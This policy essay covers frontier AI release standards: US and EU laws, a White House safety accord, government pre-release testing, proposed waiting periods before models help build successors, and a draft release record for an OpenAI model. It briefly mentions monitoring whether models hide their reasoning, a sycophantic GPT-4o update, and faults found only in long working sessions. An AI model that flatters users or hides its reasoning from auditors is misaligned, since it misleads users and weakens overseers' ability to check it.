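Developers can agree on a reporting standard even if they disagree about danger, because facts such as a launch date don't depend on what anyone thinks of the model. A procedural standard is harder because it delays releases, and they have to agree which models are worth delaying. An outcome standard also requires them to agree on which harms count, how to measure them and how much risk is too much, and a company can't sell a model that fails the test.

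New York followed this pattern. In June 2025, the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and left mostly publishing and reporting requirements.

### Proposals from researchers and industry

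In 2021, researchers at Stanford University proposed a neutral board to oversee staged releases, so that a company would not be the only judge of its own evidence. Percy Liang and colleagues, also at Stanford, described a related board in 2022. A developer would announce which models it could share, and the board would review researchers' applications, including their plans for managing the risks. The developer would still make the final decision, so such a board could not have overruled OpenAI, but it might have helped the students who copied GPT-2 because they couldn't get access to it.

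In 2023, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, published guidance on deploying models. Its advice varied with the model's ability and the type of release. It recommended that developers of the most capable models begin with staged, restricted access and consider open weights only once they were confident in their risk management. This is a procedural standard, and the developer still judges when it is confident enough.

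In 2024, Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues included staged release in a catalogue of risk measures they compiled to help standards bodies. A standards body could take the measure from the catalogue but would still have to decide which models need it and what must happen in one stage before the next can begin.

Commey's less demanding proposal is to record four dates for every model: when the developer announced it, when hosted access began, when the weights became available, and when each group could actually use it. The first three are easy to find. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2, while the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss came out the same day as their announcements. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement.

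The fourth date is much harder to find. Anyone can download K3, but a small hospital may never have the chips to run it. A record with only the first three dates would make the hospital's access look as good as a government's.

Commey also suggests ending the head start once defenders reach certain milestones, such as testing patches and protecting important systems, instead of on a fixed date. That would tie the delay to its purpose, but the developer would need to choose the milestones carefully. After almost seven months of Project Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If Anthropic had promised to wait until they had patched 90%, it might still be waiting. A useful milestone would probably cover the most serious flaws in the most widely used software, and come with a deadline for reviewing the delay.

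### What the rules require

The table covers the main laws and commitments that apply to American developers. It describes the laws as enacted, including New York's agreed amendments.

| Rule | Status | Before release | Internal use | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; companies that sign the Code also send regulators a report on the model | The Code covers risks during development, but the Act largely exempts models used only for a company's own processes | Yes, under the company's own risk criteria or by order of the European Commission |
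| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, outside audits and board oversight | Yes, because the controls apply during training too | No |

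The European rules come closest to an outcome standard. A company that signs the Code agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the most serious risks acceptable, but the company itself defines "acceptable". The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power would work well against a hosted model but not against published weights.

None of these rules requires separate approval for every checkpoint or size. Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions that a company develops from the same large training run are part of a single model's lifecycle. California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, but whether a smaller update meets that description is open to argument.

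The laws also rely on the amount of computing used in training, so they can cover one size in a family and miss another. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's line for a frontier model is 10²⁶. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for the 405B model and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the 70B model. Both are below California's compute threshold, and only the 405B model exceeds the EU's. A small model distilled from a larger one could also fall below the EU's threshold.

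Congress may replace some of the state rules. A bipartisan draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026), so the next draft could be quite different.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent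 outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and release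 a new model before its auditor has reported on anything.

The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the audit. Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI audits, sees a large loophole in the arrangement. The summary of Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is still good. A security firm might be able to confirm that a company keeps proper records without being able to judge whether a model hides its reasoning.

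Even a good audit of this kind would not establish whether a particular model is safe to release. An auditor could correctly report that the company's monitoring works as described, and the company could still accept more risk than the public would.

### Government tests before release

The US government can also test models itself. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to major models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google also gave the government early access to Argon. These arrangements let government experts find problems that a company missed, but the company can release its model regardless of what the experts find.

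A mandatory test could have the same weakness. One proposed framework would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

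That would be difficult at the pace of releases in 2026. Google alone announced Argon, Carbon and Neon in seven weeks. Suppose developers submit eight models in a month and CAISI has enough staff to test five before the deadline. The other three could go on sale without a completed test, and they might well include the most unusual models, which take the longest to assess. But without the deadline, a shortage of government staff could keep a safe model off the market for months. An agency could reduce both problems by testing models during development, as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do.

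The government also helps defenders after a flaw is found. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and send them to the defenders who need them. Commey notes that the announcement includes no data on repair times. Such data would show whether giving defenders early access had led to more protection.

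### Amodei's speed limit

Most release rules take effect when a company releases a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would also limit what companies do before release. The law would have five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. It would let the government block risky training and require a company to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

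The wait is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one and people have no time to find out what has gone wrong. It would work like a staged release inside the company. Staff and evaluators could study the new model while it had less influence over its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which draws on a Reuters report. The company has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between half and three-quarters.

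Some evidence supports a longer wait. Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview missed the worst problems, partly because those problems appeared in long working sessions. Two weeks leaves time for many such sessions. However, nobody has shown that finding a rarer fault would take more than 14 days, or that 60 would be enough.

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

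### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks had already objected to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) covers Sacks's argument that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.

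Anthropic has slowed down without a law, but its voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants for everyone. Anthropic may fear that careless rivals would overtake it if it waited longer, which is the usual argument for a common rule. The gap could also mean that it wants its competitors to bear more of the burden of waiting.

Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its details. A mandatory risk assessment that cost $10 million would take 0.02% of yearly revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10% from one that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid this imbalance by exempting smaller companies. Some of California's duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

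The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt at capture, because it would slow any company that made a large advance, and Anthropic has made several. However, it would also slow any rival about to overtake Anthropic. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse.

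Some critics therefore want more regulation, but not regulation written by Amodei. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects both Trump's view that AI needs no new rules and leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulation written independently of these companies seems a better response to the risk of capture than having no rules. Legislators could take the waiting period from Amodei's plan and ask independent experts to decide how long it lasts, which models it covers and who may grant exceptions.

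The plan's prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. The idea of requiring government permission for the strongest models predates the plan. Commey recalls that OpenAI supported licensing or registration for them in Senate testimony in 2023.

### Thresholds that don't match

Sixteen organisations promised to publish safety frameworks when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but each could choose its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one. The policies have similar parts, such as tests, safeguards and security for model weights, but the thresholds that trigger them differ between companies. For example,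 OpenAI's policy has a Critical level for hacking, while Anthropic's has no hacking threshold.

A common test score would make companies easier to compare, but it would soon be out of date. In early 2025, a standards body might reasonably have barred any model that could solve the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could then do. A year later, Mythos Preview solved most of them, and OpenAI was soon selling a comparable model to the public. The body would have had to change its threshold or forbid a model that the company and its customers considered acceptable. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes all day to say hello.

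Even an up-to-date score would not be enough to decide a release. Commey points out that two equally capable models can call for different decisions if attackers already have a substitute for one but not the other, or if defenders can act more quickly on one than the other. A more practical standard would have every developer run a few common tests and explain its decision, without letting any score automatically block a release. Outsiders could then see when two companies had treated similar results differently.

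### Open weights and foreign developers

A standard for hosted models can rely partly on monitoring after launch, but a standard for open weights has to require enough evidence before release. A common standard could put both kinds of model through the same early stages, then require developers to test the effects of hostile retraining before they publish weights. OpenAI ran such tests for gpt-oss, so at least a wealthy company can meet this requirement. A university or small company might need a public laboratory to run the tests.

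The standard would also have to work across borders. All six companies in the White House accord are American. The Seoul signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. According to Commey, China requires security assessments and filings for certain public AI services, but its 2023 rules don't cover research or internal use, and they give the government no power to recall copies of a model held abroad. American limits on chip exports can slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained.

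American developers have a reason to resist a strict outcome standard, since a foreign model could fill the gap left by one they withhold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The group spent less than a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. The argument is stronger if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they do.

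This problem would affect a reporting standard much less. An American company loses little by publishing the date on which it gave hospitals access, even if Moonshot doesn't do the same. Outsiders could also fill in many of Moonshot's dates, since the launch and the release of the weights were public.

### Small changes and quiet requests

A standard needs some rule for deciding which model changes require a full report, because requiring one for every checkpoint would be impractical. For EleutherAI's Pythia family, that would have meant 2,464 reports on models that nobody considered dangerous.

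A rise in ability should not be the only trigger. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 changed how the model treated people much more than what it could do. A better rule would require a new entry when a developer changes a model's abilities, behaviour, safeguards, tools or group of users by more than a stated amount. As in Google's framework, developers should compare each version with the last one that got a full report, so that several small changes can together require a new entry. For minor updates, a line with the date and the reason for skipping the full tests would be enough.

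Informal requests from governments are harder to standardise. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was public, and outsiders could see when it ended. With a private request, such as the one that limited GPT-5.6, outsiders may not know what officials asked for, what evidence they had or what would satisfy them. A company can refuse a request in principle, but may not want to anger a government that can issue an order instead.

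A reporting standard could require a company to disclose any government request for a restriction, including which agency made it and when it ended. If the reason was secret, the company could say so and show it to a court or a legislative committee. The public could then count the requests and notice any that never ended, although officials could still make unreasonable ones.

### A release record for GPT-6 Astra

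The proposals contain enough material for a one-page record that any developer could complete. It would include Commey's four dates, the reason for any restriction, the evidence, and what would change the decision. It would also have room for most of the Commey memorandum: the groups that a release would affect, the time each would need to find a substitute, and the events that should reopen the decision, such as a new foreign open-weight model or a large fall in running costs.

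The draft below applies the idea to Astra, one of the best-documented launches of 2026. Details marked "missing" appear in neither the company statements nor the news reports discussed here, but OpenAI may have published some of them elsewhere.

| Field | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | One model under two sets of rules, standard and Daybreak Blue | How each tested checkpoint differed from the released one |
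| Internal use | OpenAI had used a version on mathematics problems by 1 August | When staff first got access, and how many had it |
| Announcement | OpenAI had called it the next major model by 1 August | The planned release date before the delay |
| Hosted access | General release on 3 September; advanced security functions for a few testers, then others in phases | The date and size of each phase |
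| Weights | Withheld | Whether OpenAI would ever publish them, and under what conditions |
| Use by each group | | When defenders deployed repairs made with Astra |
| Reason for restriction | Critical rating for cybersecurity | How much the cost of serving the model mattered, if at all |
| Evidence | OpenAI's tests, and results from several outside groups | The more detailed internal report on safeguards |
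| Substitutes | | How soon attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere |
| Government role | | Whether officials asked for access or limits |
| Condition for wider access | More precise safeguards, better identity checks and closer monitoring | The required results and a review date |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | | Events that would make OpenAI restrict the model further |

OpenAI has already published much of what a reporting standard would cover, especially its test results. Most of the gaps concern what happened to each group after the launch and what would later change the decision. OpenAI must know some of the missing details, such as the dates when it admitted new groups, and could add them without helping an attacker.

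The company would need outside help to fill in other fields. OpenAI can record when a hospital got access, but only the hospital or its software supplier knows when a repair was installed. A developer could require a short report on this as a condition of early access. An independent group such as the AI Security Institute would be better placed to estimate when a substitute became available, because a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to exaggerate how good the alternatives are.

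A company that wants to hide the required results from attackers could publish a hash of them, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of software flaws, and reveal them when it widens access. Outsiders could then confirm that the company hadn't lowered its standard after seeing the actual results. The company would have to include a long random string in the hashed text, because otherwise anyone could work out a simple percentage by trying every possibility.

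The record would be most useful if developers started it before launch and kept every earlier version. A company that writes its conditions after launch can choose ones it has already met. Commey argues that without records kept from the start, nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that never protected anyone.
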